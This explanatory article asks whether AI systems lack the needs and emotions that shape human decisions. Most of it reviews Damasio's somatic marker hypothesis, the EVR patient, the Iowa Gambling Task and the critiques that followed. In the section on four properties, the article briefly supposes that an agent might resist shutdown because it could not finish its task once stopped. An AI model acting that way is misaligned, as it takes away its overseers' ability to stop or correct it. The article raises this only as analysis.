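# Biological needs, emotion and good decisions in humans and AI systems

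## What are biological needs and emotions, and what do AI systems have instead?

Humans make decisions with bodies that need food, water, sleep and warmth, and with emotions such as fear, anger and sympathy that change what they notice and are ready to do. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no such bodies, so they have no metabolism to maintain and do not get hungry or tired. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the systems better or worse at making decisions, and most of the disagreement is over two claims.

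According to the steadiness claim, a machine that never tires or feels fear should decide more steadily than a person. A loan officer at the end of a long shift, worried about her own job, may judge the fortieth application differently from the first, but a program should judge both by the same standard because it doesn't tire and has no job to lose. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) defends the part of this claim about self-interest. He argues that language models take their goals from users' requests, so they lack the motives for self-preservation, dominance and competition over resources that evolution gave to animals. *Justice After Identity* (2026) is more guarded, suggesting that the apparent impartiality of present models may depend on their having no lasting stakes, and that a system tasked with maximising a company's performance could face conflicts between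 that objective and justice.

The stakes claim is that a machine with nothing at stake can be expected to decide badly, or not to care how its decisions turn out. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including the neurologist Antonio Damasio, argue that organisms cope with new situations and look after one another because they are vulnerable and can die. They argue that current AI systems are brittle in new situations and have no motive of their own to protect anyone. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes Damasio's studies of patients who kept their measured intelligence after frontal lobe damage but lost normal emotional responses and made ruinous choices. In *Robot says* (2018), the philosopher Margaret Boden described AI systems as things "for which nothing matters".

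Both claims could be true. A system free of fatigue and self-interest could still judge poorly what is important. In that case, lacking needs and emotions would make some kinds of decision worse and others better. However, arguments on both sides tend to treat needs, drives, emotions and feelings as one thing.

### Needs, drives and homeostasis

A biological need is something an organism must obtain or keep within limits to stay alive, such as food, sleep or a body temperature within a few degrees of normal. Organisms act to meet their needs. Heylighen illustrates this by comparing a river, which does nothing to refill itself when it runs dry, with a thirsty animal, which will travel a long way to find a water hole. A plant in dry soil will likewise send its roots deeper. Natural selection explains this behavior, since organisms that failed to act on their needs left no descendants.

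Homeostasis is the process of keeping internal conditions, such as blood sugar, within the range that allows survival. A drive is a state, such as hunger, that pushes an organism to meet a need. *The nature of feelings* (Damasio and Carvalho, 2013) divides this regulation into steps: a condition drifts out of range, nerves detect the drift, the brain starts a coordinated correction, and the nerves detect that the correction is complete, which stops it. In thirst, for example, the blood becomes too concentrated, the mouth dries, the kidneys retain water, and the person becomes irritable and tired until a drink restores the balance.

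A thermostat has all of these parts too, but it doesn't depend on the result. The set temperature is for the householder's benefit, and the thermostat works just as well in a cold house. The sequence also leaves out the experience of being thirsty, which is a separate matter.

### Emotion and feeling

Emotion has no agreed definition; *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory* cites a review that collected 92 candidates. For questions about decisions, it is most useful to define an emotion by what it does, as a coordinated change in body, attention and readiness to act in response to something that matters to the organism. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) defines it in nearly the same way but includes the subjective feeling. When a hiker meets a bear, her heart and breathing speed up, cortisol and adrenaline enter her blood, her sensitivity to pain falls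 and her attention fixes on the animal. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) argues that such changes are part of the fear rather than consequences of it.

A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion or a bodily state. Damasio and Carvalho distinguish feelings from emotions even when ordinary language uses one word for both. "Fear" can mean the racing heart and the readiness to run, or the experience of being afraid. The distinction matters for machines because an engineer can look inside an artificial system for something that redirects its processing as fear redirects a person's, but there is no accepted test for whether the system experiences anything.

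Emotions also differ in where they come from. An integral emotion arises from the decision at hand, while an incidental emotion carries over from something unrelated. *The role of emotions in cancer patients' decision-making* describes a patient who has both, being afraid because of the diagnosis and still angry about a quarrel with a spouse. Only the fear bears on the choice of treatment, but the anger can still affect how the patient takes in information about it. Lerner and colleagues treat integral emotion as a legitimate input to a decision and incidental emotion as an irrelevant one, but they warn that integral emotions can also mislead. The steadiness claim is most plausible for incidental emotion, since an assistant that had no earlier quarrel has no anger to carry over.

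### How emotions serve needs, and where they come apart

In Damasio's view, emotions exist because bodies can fail. He and Carvalho treat drives and emotions as two kinds of built-in action programme that protect or restore the body's internal balance. Drives such as thirst mostly respond to conditions inside the body, while emotions such as fear and disgust mostly respond to things outside it, whether present or remembered. Fear, for example, gets a hiker away from a bear before he is injured. Damasio and Carvalho hypothesise that feelings evolved because they add to what these programmes do. A creature that feels pain, for instance, has to attend to it and learns more readily what caused it and what relieved it.

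Bodily regulation and feeling are less closely connected than this summary suggests. The body regulates heart rate, hormones and immunity without any accompanying feeling. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which people normally do not notice but which becomes an urgent feeling when the supply of air is in doubt. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux goes further. According to a review of his book *The Four Realms of Existence*, he describes much the same bodily regulation as Damasio without bringing in feelings at all.

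People can also have emotions about things their bodies don't need. Damasio and Carvalho note that learning extends the goals of homeostasis to money, power and drugs. For example, a gambler can get excited about a card that meets no bodily need, and an addict's craving can work against several of the body's needs.

The implications for machines depend on whether emotion and judgement only originated in biological needs or still require them to work. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that needs are only the origin. On this view, organisms became intelligent because survival is a difficult, long-running goal in a changing world, and another equally difficult goal would have had the same effect. Christov-Moore and colleagues hold that emotion and judgement depend on vulnerability itself. The gambler's case shows that an emotional system which evolved to protect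 a body can serve other goals, but it doesn't settle the question because he still has a body.

### What stands in the place of a drive

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. In the first stage of training, a program feeds the network passages of writing, and the network assigns probabilities to possible next words. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that actually follows. This error is zero if the probability was 1, and large if the probability was close to 0. The program then adjusts the network's values to reduce the error, which is the training objective.

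Developers usually then train the model to act as an assistant. The model produces whole answers, and each answer receives a score, called the reward, which may reflect the preferences of human raters or an automatic check that a piece of code runs. Developers adjust the model further to make high-scoring answers more likely. Once the model is in use, people give it instructions, such as to summarise a contract.

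An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing actions and using tools. Most current agents consist of a language model and software that carries out the model's chosen actions and returns the results. *Artificial Id* (2026) observes that this software, which is outside the model, organises the agent's objectives, its evaluation, and when it continues or stops. A person stops eating because satiety ends their hunger, whereas an agent may stop because the software detects that the task is complete or the budget is spent.

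The training objective and the reward are not much like hunger. They act on the model during training, after which its values normally stay fixed and it receives no more reward. They resemble natural selection, which shaped animals but is not something they want. Selection did, however, leave animals with internal stand-ins, for which Heylighen borrows the term "vicarious selectors". One example is the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Whether training leaves comparable stand-ins inside a language model is an empirical question. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* argues that a purely predictive model ranks nothing as good or bad and represents only which symbols go together. That may be true of the first stage of training, but reward does rank answers, so the argument applies less to today's assistants. Heylighen thinks that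 models absorb human values from the text they learn from.

An instruction is closer to a drive because it directs behaviour as the system acts. But it comes from someone else, and the next request replaces it.

A model stops running if its data centre loses power or cooling, but engineers, utilities and control systems regulate that supply, not the model itself. A robot vacuum that returns to its dock when its battery runs low is more like an animal in this respect than a language model is, yet *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) notes that people do not readily credit it with feelings. Christov-Moore and colleagues would also ask whether the machine is mortal. They call an agent mortal only if it can enter a state from which it cannot continue and no outside reset can rescue it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial, error and reward, a failed run ends and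 the next one begins.

### Four properties that the debate runs together

A system can have any one of these without the others: needs, goals, states that work like emotions, and feelings.

| | Needs | Goals | States that work like emotions | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plant in dry soil | Yes | Only in the thin sense that its roots grow towards water | No | No good evidence |
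| Robot vacuum | Something similar: it must recharge | Yes, from its maker | No | Few people think so |
| Language-model agent | None that it regulates | Yes, from training and instructions | In dispute | Unknown |

Many arguments about AI draw conclusions about one column from another without support. A chess program pursues checkmate but has no needs, so a system can have goals without needs. *Justice After Identity* distinguishes between a model that merely writes as though it wants to survive, a system whose continued operation advances an objective that someone assigned to it, and a system that experiences its existence as valuable. Even without a survival drive or fear, an agent could resist shutdown because it cannot finish its task once stopped. Heylighen doubts that such general motives would arise, arguing that no physical computer could work out a complete formula for scoring outcomes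 in the real world. But an agent does not need a complete formula to act on the fact that it cannot deliver a report after its process is terminated.

Inferring feeling from emotion-like states is just as doubtful. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, have reported "functional emotions" in one of its models. These are internal states that shape behaviour as an emotion would, and the researchers do not claim that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross dispute whether the states do enough of what emotions do to count as emotions. They say explicitly that a system could lack conscious feeling and still have emotions in their sense.

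### Three standards for a good decision

Whether needs and emotions improve decisions depends on what makes a decision good. By one standard, a good decision serves the decision-maker's own aims. Pham calls this material rationality in *Emotion and Rationality* (2007). Compulsive gambling is irrational in this sense because it goes against the gambler's interests.

Another standard is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that psychologists use to study decisions, provides an example. In the version that Dunn and colleagues describe, every card from deck B pays $100, but one card in ten also carries a penalty of $1,250. Ten cards bring in $1,000 and cost $1,250, an average loss of $25 a card. Every card from deck D pays only $50, but one card in ten carries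 a penalty of $250, so the average gain is $25 a card. This standard is nearly the same as serving one's aims if the decider sets the values, but the two differ when someone else sets them, as an experimenter does by counting dollars.

The remaining standard is that the decision is morally right. Pham groups moral standards, social goals and evolutionary purposes under ecological rationality, but evolution has favoured plenty of conduct that nobody would defend as moral, so it is safer to keep morality separate. He also lists logical rationality, which requires consistency. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The steadiness claim is about consistency, but consistency is not enough for good decisions, because a player who takes deck B every time is consistent and still goes broke.

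Pham's example of a bystander who sees an armed mugging shows how the standards can conflict. If the bystander wants above all to get home unhurt, walking on serves that aim. Another standard is expected value, measured here by the number of people seriously injured. Suppose that the victim has a 40 per cent chance of injury if nobody interferes, and that the victim and the bystander each have a 15 per cent chance if the bystander steps in. Stepping in lowers expected injuries from 0.4 to 0.3, so it is better by expected value. If each person's risk were 25 per cent instead, stepping in would raise expected injuries to 0.5, and walking on would be better. Yet many people would still admire the bystander who stepped in, and Pham thinks that one could hardly call the act irrational.

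If a good decision is one that serves the decision-maker's own aims, we also have to ask whose aims count when an AI system decides, since it may have none beyond those its developers and users gave it. An agent told to book the cheapest flight may book one with a nine-hour overnight layover. The agent did what the user asked, but the user forgot to mention that they would pay more for a flight that let them sleep.

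## What happened to the decisions of people who lost normal emotional responses?

The stakes claim owes much of its influence to one man, known to researchers as EVR and called Elliot in Damasio's book *Descartes' Error* (1994). Up to the age of 35, EVR was careful and responsible at home and at work. Surgery to remove a brain tumour then damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eye sockets. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, describe what happened next, drawing on Eslinger and Damasio's 1985 case report. EVR lost his job because he had become unreliable and disorganised. He started an ill-advised business and went bankrupt. His long marriage ended, he soon began a relationship with a disreputable partner that also failed, and he had to move in with his parents.

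Despite these problems, EVR scored at a normal or superior level on almost every standard measure of intelligence, language and attention, so well that some people took him for a malingerer. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, report that he had a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person must work out a hidden sorting rule and abandon it when it changes without warning. His memory was intact and he was not impulsive. His solutions to the social problems and ethical dilemmas that examiners described were about as good as those of healthy people. In his own life, however, he tended to choose unsuitable friends and business partners, as Dunn and colleagues note, so he seems to have known what was sensible without acting on it.

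### Other patients

People often compare EVR to Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through Gage's eye socket and out of the top of his skull. In the usual account, Gage survived with his intellect apparently intact but became a poor judge of people and money and could not hold a job. Malcolm Macmillan, a psychologist who studied the historical record, questioned this account. There is good evidence that Gage's personality changed soon after the accident, but no scientist independently examined him in the years that followed, and storytellers may have exaggerated how badly the rest of his life went. EVR's case is much better evidence because researchers scanned his brain and tested him repeatedly.

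Other patients resembled EVR. Schneider and Koenigs cite a 1975 report by Blumer and Benson on several people who became apathetic, irritable and tactless after damage to the lower frontal lobes. Their decisions ruined their careers and private lives, although they showed little or no loss of intelligence on standard tests. Barrash and colleagues later studied a larger group with vmPFC damage on both sides and found blunted emotional experience, poor decisions and a lack of insight into their own condition. These patients were also irritable and had a low tolerance for frustration, so they still had some emotions.

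One reason ordinary tests miss the problem may be that the examiner defines the task and there is usually one right answer. Patients do worse when they have to organise the task themselves. In the multiple errands test, for example, a person goes round a shopping centre with a list of errands. Three patients with frontal lobe damage did this inefficiently and broke the rules, and a later study linked the difficulty to the vmPFC in particular. When another researcher asked people to search for an apartment, vmPFC patients took longer than healthy people and found fewer workable options. In a 2017 study, vmPFC patients kept choosing foods they had already eaten their fill of, while other people switched to different foods.

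### What had happened to their emotions?

EVR and similar patients had trouble expressing emotion and experiencing feelings in situations where other people normally would. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues measured this physically by recording skin conductance responses. These are brief changes in sweating, detected by electrodes on the skin, that researchers use as a sign of emotional arousal.

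The experiment compared healthy people, patients with brain damage outside the frontal lobes, and patients who had both vmPFC damage and a record of bad decisions. All three groups had normal sweat responses to a loud noise or a deep breath, which showed that the patients' sweat glands and the nerves serving them still worked. The researchers then showed everyone neutral pictures, such as landscapes and abstract patterns, and disturbing ones of social catastrophes or mutilated bodies. The healthy people and the patients with damage elsewhere responded to the disturbing pictures, but the vmPFC patients did not.

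A loud noise startles people whether or not they understand it, but a picture of a catastrophe disturbs only those who know what it means. Damasio thinks that the brain handles the noise through a simpler route that can bypass the cortex, while for complex scenes the vmPFC has to connect what a person knows about the situation with the body's reaction. The patients still had the knowledge and could still react, but the knowledge no longer set off the reaction.

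### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio reasoned that the change in the patients' emotions might explain the change in their decisions. His somatic marker hypothesis is that bodily ("somatic") emotional signals, or the brain's simulation of them, steer people's choices between complex options by marking options as good or bad.

For example, suppose Tom lost his savings in a business he started with a charming friend, and now another charming friend offers him a partnership.

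1. Tom has already done the necessary learning. When he lost his savings he felt sick and frightened, and his vmPFC stored a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state. Damasio thinks that the vmPFC holds only the link. Other parts of the brain store the facts, and the bodily state needs no storage because the brain can produce it again.
2. Tom imagines accepting the offer. He remembers relevant facts and pictures how the partnership might turn out.
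3. The imagined outcome activates the link, which brings back some of the old bodily state. This can happen in two ways. In the "body loop", the brain changes the heart, gut and muscles and then senses those changes. In the "as-if loop", the parts of the brain that sense the body go straight into the pattern they would have shown, and the body itself does not have to change.
4. The bodily pattern marks the imagined outcome as bad. Tom may notice this as a sinking feeling, or it may put him off without his being aware of it.
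5. Tom drops the partnership early. He then weighs the costs and benefits of his remaining options, such as keeping his job or starting a smaller business alone.

Damasio claims that emotion aids reasoning, rather than replacing it, by shortening the list of things a person has to reason about. He also claims that some bodily signals strengthen attention and working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Shortening the list can save a lot of work. If Tom has five options and each could turn out in four ways, he has 20 combinations to consider. If each combination leads to another choice of the same size, and then to another, the number grows to 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. Dropping three of the five options at every stage leaves 8 × 8 × 8, or 512.

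People without markers would have to reason through far more possibilities, with nothing to make one option stand out from another. Damasio expects them either to be slow and make mistakes or to choose randomly and on impulse, and he reports seeing both patterns in patients with vmPFC damage. He expects losing the markers to be catastrophic in personal and social matters but harmless in situations that never had much to do with bodily states.

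Damasio suspects that evolution reused machinery that had long helped animals to survive, which would explain why a business decision can involve the gut. Such a system would be useful in dealings with other people because they bring rewards and punishments, and therefore pleasure, pain and changes in homeostasis.

The hypothesis requires that something evaluate the options before or during reasoning, drawing on what happened last time. It doesn't require feelings. Damasio writes that many everyday decisions happen without them, because a bodily signal (or the simulation of one) can influence a choice while the person pays no attention to it.

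### The Iowa Gambling Task

For years, researchers had no laboratory test that could detect what was wrong with EVR. Bechara and colleagues at the University of Iowa designed the Iowa Gambling Task to do this. A player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and tries to make as much profit as possible by drawing cards from four decks that look the same. The player turns over one card at a time and can switch decks at any point. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty, but the player learns the amounts only after turning the card. The game ends after 100 cards, although players don't know this in advance.

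Chiu and Lin (2007), in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, give the complete schedule of payments. The first ten cards in each deck work like this:

| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winnings on every card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Penalty on card 3 | $150 | None | $50 | None |
| Penalty on card 5 | $300 | None | $50 | None |
| Penalty on card 7 | $200 | None | $50 | None |
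| Penalty on card 9 | $250 | $1,250 | $50 | None |
| Penalty on card 10 | $350 | None | $50 | $250 |
| Total winnings | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Total penalties | $1,250 | $1,250 | $250 | $250 |
| **Net result** | **−$250** | **−$250** | **+$250** | **+$250** |

The penalties move around in later sets of ten cards, and those in deck C vary between $25 and $75, but the totals stay the same. After 40 cards, decks A and B have each lost $1,000, and decks C and D have each gained $1,000. (Dunn and colleagues give the penalties in deck A as $35 to $150, but five penalties of that size could not add up to $1,250.)

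The bad decks look better at first. Someone who starts with deck B makes $800 from the first eight cards, then loses $1,150 on the ninth. Deck A is more erratic, but a player who takes nine cards from it still breaks even. Decks C and D seem to pay little by comparison. To do well, a player has to give up the larger immediate payments for a better total.

Players could work out which decks are best by adding up the results of each one, but they can't easily do this during the game. Bechara and colleagues asked some healthy people with superior memory and intelligence to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, and even they could not give the net gain or loss for each deck. Players have to rely on a rough sense of which decks are risky. The researchers thought this made the game similar to the decisions EVR got wrong in life, such as whom to go into business with, because nobody can calculate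 the outcomes of those decisions exactly either.

### Why did the patients keep choosing the bad decks?

In the 1994 study, Bechara and colleagues gave the game to 44 healthy adults aged 20 to 79 and compared them with EVR and other patients with vmPFC damage, four men and two women aged 43 to 84. Both groups began by trying all four decks. The healthy players at first kept returning to decks A and B, probably because those decks paid more, but gradually moved to C and D. The patients continued to prefer A and B. Damasio adds that the patients lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

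Nine patients with damage in other brain areas, several of whom had memory problems, played about as well as the healthy group, so brain damage in general did not explain the result. EVR took the test again a month later, again the day after that, and again six months later, and he never improved. Five healthy people did improve when they repeated it, so his poor results were not due to lack of practice.

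The researchers picked vmPFC patients who were already making bad decisions in everyday life. This was reasonable for a study meant to find a test for their problem, and the test did detect it. But we cannot tell from the study how many people with vmPFC damage have the problem.

A person might keep choosing decks A and B because they want the $100 so much that nothing else counts, because they don't mind the penalties, or because they give little weight to anything beyond the next card. The patients did react somewhat to penalties. After a large loss they avoided the deck, as healthy players did, but returned to it after a few more cards.

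In *Characterization of the decision-making deficit of patients with ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions*, Bechara, Tranel and Damasio (2000) tried to separate these explanations by reversing the game, so that the penalties came first and the rewards were unpredictable. The good decks had large immediate penalties but even larger rewards later, and the bad decks had small penalties but even smaller rewards. Someone who craved rewards or didn't mind penalties should have chosen the good decks and done well. The patients did badly again, which suggests that the immediate result was guiding them, whether it was a gain or a loss.

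The researchers also made the bad decks worse, by raising the later penalties or lowering the later rewards, but the patients still did worse than healthy players. Bechara and colleagues called the condition "myopia for the future". The name fits EVR's life fairly well, since a new business or a new partner can be attractive at first and cause trouble later. But it only describes the problem, which Damasio's hypothesis was meant to explain.

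### Sweating before a bad choice

If somatic markers exist, healthy players should show a bodily reaction before they choose from a bad deck. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) describes a test of this prediction with 7 patients with frontal lobe damage and 12 healthy people. The researchers measured skin conductance throughout the game. They left longer gaps between cards than usual, typically more than 15 seconds, so that the sweating caused by one card could die down before the next choice.

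Both groups sweated more after they won or lost money. After some experience with the game, the healthy players also began to have a skin conductance response in the few seconds before they chose a card from deck A or B. These anticipatory responses grew as the game went on and were larger than the responses before a choice from deck C or D. The patients had no anticipatory responses.

So the patients were not simply unemotional. They reacted to losing $1,250 but not to the prospect of losing it. This matched how they played, because they avoided a deck just after they had lost money on it and returned to it a few cards later. It also fitted Damasio's hypothesis, since the penalty itself could still produce a bodily state, but thinking about the deck could no longer bring that state back.

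However, Damasio acknowledged that the timing could have another explanation. The healthy players may have first worked out that decks A and B were bad, and then sweated because they knew they were taking a risk. In that case the sweating would result from their understanding and might not affect their choice. Damasio thought this less likely, partly because healthy players in his laboratory seemed to start sweating before they had any idea which decks were bad.

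### Knowing which decks are bad

To find out which came first, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, measured what players knew as well as how they played and sweated. Dunn and colleagues describe the design. Ten healthy people and six patients with vmPFC damage played the game, and the researchers interrupted them every ten cards to ask what they thought was going on. From the answers, the researchers divided the game into four periods:

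- In the pre-punishment period, the player had not yet met a penalty.
- In the pre-hunch period, the player had met penalties but had no idea how the game worked.
- In the hunch period, the player had a guess about which decks were good and bad.
- In the conceptual period, the player clearly understood which decks were good and bad.

During the pre-hunch period, the healthy players began to sweat before choosing from the bad decks and began to favour the good ones. About 30 per cent of them never reached the conceptual period but still played normally. The researchers interpreted this to mean that these players had learned to avoid the bad decks without being able to say why.

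Half of the patients reached the conceptual period, when they could tell the researchers which decks were bad, but they still played badly. This is the closest the laboratory came to reproducing what happened to EVR, who could solve a social problem when an examiner described it but handled the same sort of problem badly in his own life. It is also hard to argue that these patients failed simply because they didn't understand the game.

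The comparison involves very few people. About three healthy people played well without full understanding, and three patients played badly despite having it. It also depends on the interviews, because a player who knows more than the questions bring out will seem to be acting on instinct. Other researchers later disputed the interpretation for similar reasons, and Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied to one such challenge in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005).

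### What did the researchers take this to prove?

The Iowa researchers concluded that reasoning and knowledge are not enough for good decisions under uncertainty, and that an emotional signal also has to mark the possible outcomes as good or bad, starting before a person consciously understands the situation. In the 1997 paper they suggested that without such signals "overt knowledge may be insufficient to ensure advantageous behavior". On this account, the patients could think about future outcomes, but those outcomes did not influence them enough to outweigh the $100 on the next card.

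In 1994, Bechara and colleagues suggested another explanation, that the patients might picture the future well but be unable to hold the picture in working memory long enough to reason about it. They thought their early results favoured missing markers, or a combination of the two explanations. Damasio later combined them by proposing that markers normally help to sustain attention and working memory, so losing them could make thoughts about the future fade too quickly. A patient might then fail to act on a future loss because it has no emotional weight, because he no longer has it in mind, or because the first problem causes the second.

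The results became a popular argument against an old ideal of the purely rational decision-maker, who does better by keeping emotion out of decisions. EVR seemed close to that ideal, with superior intelligence and little emotion to interfere, but his life fell apart. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has retold a case of this sort in discussing AI, and such cases appeal to people who doubt that intelligence alone will give machines good judgement. A language model might be able to explain which deck is bad and still choose from it, as the three patients did.

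The Iowa studies don't provide enough evidence for that conclusion about machines, even if the researchers were right about their patients. EVR's brain had worked in a particular way for 35 years before surgery removed a part that the rest had come to depend on. A machine that never had a body or somatic markers might have some other way to give weight to future losses, and Damasio's proposal, which is about people, doesn't rule this out.

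## Was the loss of emotion what made their decisions bad?

The Iowa patients had lost both their normal emotional responses and their ability to make good decisions, and Damasio concluded that the first loss caused the second. But the same brain damage can cause two problems without one causing the other. A stroke on the left side of the brain often leaves someone unable to speak or move their right hand, though speech does not depend on the hand. The vmPFC contains nearly a dozen areas, and a tumour or injury usually damages several of them at once. The patients' damage might have included one area that supports emotional responses and a neighbouring one that supports choice.

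### What did healthy players know?

The Iowa researchers claimed that healthy players choose well before they know which decks are good. They judged what players knew from the answers to two open questions, one about what was going on in the game and one about how the player felt about it. A player with a half-formed idea might not mention it when asked such questions.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, gave the game to 40 undergraduates. Half of them answered the original questions and half answered a much more detailed questionnaire, after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. The detailed version asked players to rate each deck and to name the one they would pick if they had to stay with it for the rest of the game. It also asked them to estimate what each deck paid per card, how many cards in ten carried a loss,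 and how large the average loss was. From these estimates the researchers worked out what the player ought to expect from the deck:

expected result per card = winnings − (number of losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss

For deck B, the correct answer is 100 − 0.1 × 1,250, or −$25.

Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks with the best average result for that player so far. The Iowa researchers had counted every card from decks A and B as a bad choice, even though those decks pay better at the start and players have only their own experience to go on.

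At every round of questions, including the one after 20 cards, most players knew which decks had been best for them. They identified those decks more reliably in their answers than in their choices. Almost everyone who chose well could also give estimates that justified the choice. One of the two clearest exceptions seemed to be choosing at random, and the other gave sensible reasons in words, but her numbers were wrong.

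This doesn't prove that conscious knowledge caused players' choices. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that the same memories could influence a player's answers and choices by separate routes. They claim only that explaining how healthy people play doesn't require an unconscious emotional signal.

In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues accepted the finding but denied that it damaged the hypothesis. They wrote that the central idea was that emotional signals assist thinking, whether or not the person is aware of the signals or the facts. Dunn and colleagues regard this as a retreat, because the Iowa group had earlier emphasized signals that work before awareness. But Bechara and colleagues also asked a good question: if sweating before a bad choice results from knowing that the deck is bad, why did the patients who knew this not sweat?

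Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the damage might stop knowledge from affecting both choice and the parts of the brain that control sweating. That is possible, but it doesn't explain how someone can know that a deck is bad and keep choosing it, which they admitted was still an open question.

Some healthy players knew which decks were good and still chose bad ones, which Bechara and colleagues also took as evidence that knowledge was not enough. Maia and McClelland (2005) had a simpler explanation. Players who are not yet certain should occasionally try the other decks to learn more about them, so some apparently bad choices are sensible exploration. On timing, they reported that at least 80 per cent of their players knew by card 50 that C and D were the good decks. The Iowa data had shown no statistically significant difference in sweating between good and bad decks before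 about that point. But Maia and McClelland had not measured sweating, so neither side had both detailed questions and skin recordings from the same players.

### The popularity of deck B

Both sides in this exchange assumed that healthy players learn to avoid the bad decks. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) obtained the players' original choices and counted the cards drawn from each deck separately.

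| Average number of cards taken, out of 100 | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players who answered the original questions | 14.40 | 27.00 | 30.65 | 27.95 |
| Players who answered the detailed questionnaire | 14.50 | 21.95 | 30.95 | 32.60 |

Decks A and B lose the same amount in the long run, but players in both groups took far more cards from B. Those who answered the original questions took about as many from B as from either good deck. Players probably preferred B to A because they come out behind on only one of every ten cards from B, compared with five of every ten from A. Chiu and colleagues conclude that players mainly follow the frequency of wins and losses, and that neither somatic markers nor knowledge of the totals explains this.

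They may be overstating it. A player drawing at random would take 25 cards from deck B, so 27 is hardly a strong preference, and the count includes early draws, when deck B was paying well. The result is still awkward for Damasio, because a marker that records painful losses should put people off a deck that costs them $1,250 on a single card. It is also awkward for Maia and McClelland, because players kept returning to deck B even though they could estimate its average result.

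Other laboratories have found the same thing. Chiu and colleagues cite a review in which 58 of 86 studies showed a preference for deck B. They looked more closely at 41 of these studies that included patients with psychiatric conditions or brain injuries. In 23 of the 41, the comparison group took more than 25 cards from deck B. The usual score, which compares the good decks with the bad ones, still separated patients from the comparison group in 28 of the 41. The game therefore does detect a problem in many patients, even though healthy people don't play it as its designers expected. According to Dunn and colleagues, about 20 per cent of healthy adults take more cards from the bad decks than from the good ones, and presumably few of them have problems like EVR's in their daily lives.

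### Trouble giving up a first preference

Decks A and B look better at first, so a successful player has to form a preference for them and later abandon it. Maia and McClelland suggested that vmPFC patients fail because they can't make this switch, which psychologists call reversal learning.

In a 1994 study by Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes saw one of two patterns at a time on a touch screen. They gained a point for touching one pattern and for leaving the other alone, and lost a point if they did the opposite. Once the patients had learned this rule, the experimenters reversed it. The patients could report that the rule had changed, but they did not change their behaviour to match. Critics noted that some of the damage extended beyond the vmPFC, but Fellows and Farah later found much the same problem in patients whose damage was confined to it. These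 patients learned the first rule normally and had trouble only when it was reversed.

Fellows and Farah (2005) then applied the idea to the card game. They reordered the cards within each deck so that decks A and B no longer had an advantage at the start, but kept the payments and long-run totals the same. In this version, the vmPFC patients did as well as healthy players.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the patients failed because they had no somatic markers. Players still had to find out by experience which decks were bad, could not easily calculate the totals, and had to turn down the $100 cards. If patients need an emotional warning to avoid a bad deck, they should have failed this version too. They seem able to learn that a deck is bad if they have not first learned that it is good.

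Reversal would also explain why the patients did badly in the version of the game in which the penalties came first. The good decks began with the larger penalties, so the bad decks again looked better at the start. The Iowa researchers had attributed both failures to "myopia for the future". Maia and McClelland object that no card in the original game has a delayed penalty. Each penalty comes with its card, so even someone who thought only about the next card would do better to choose from C or D.

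Bechara and colleagues replied that a person needs some kind of "stop" signal to drop an old preference, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They also pointed out that many vmPFC patients, including EVR, do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which involves a change of rule. Maia answered that the sorting test requires a different kind of change, such as switching from sorting by colour to sorting by shape. This kind of change depends on the sides of the frontal lobes, while learning that a once-rewarding object has turned bad depends on the vmPFC.

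Other evidence suggests that performance in the game depends on more than reversal learning. Dunn and colleagues describe a study in which people with schizophrenia and marked negative symptoms, such as apathy, learned the original game normally. When the experimenters then changed which decks were good, these players did no better than chance. They had managed the original game despite being poor at reversals, although a mild difficulty with reversals might have shown up only after repeated changes.

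The reordered game is the best single piece of evidence against the Iowa interpretation. But groups of patients with the same brain damage are usually small, and a small study can miss a real difference. Maia also concedes that markers could still play a more limited role in helping people reverse a preference.

It is less clear how much of EVR's life this explains. Two studies, one by Rolls and colleagues and one by Fellows and Farah, found that patients with more trouble reversing a preference also had more trouble in daily life. Someone with this problem might stay too long with a business partner who had once been reliable. But EVR also entered ventures that looked unwise from the beginning, where he had no earlier success to unlearn.

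### People with less feedback from the body

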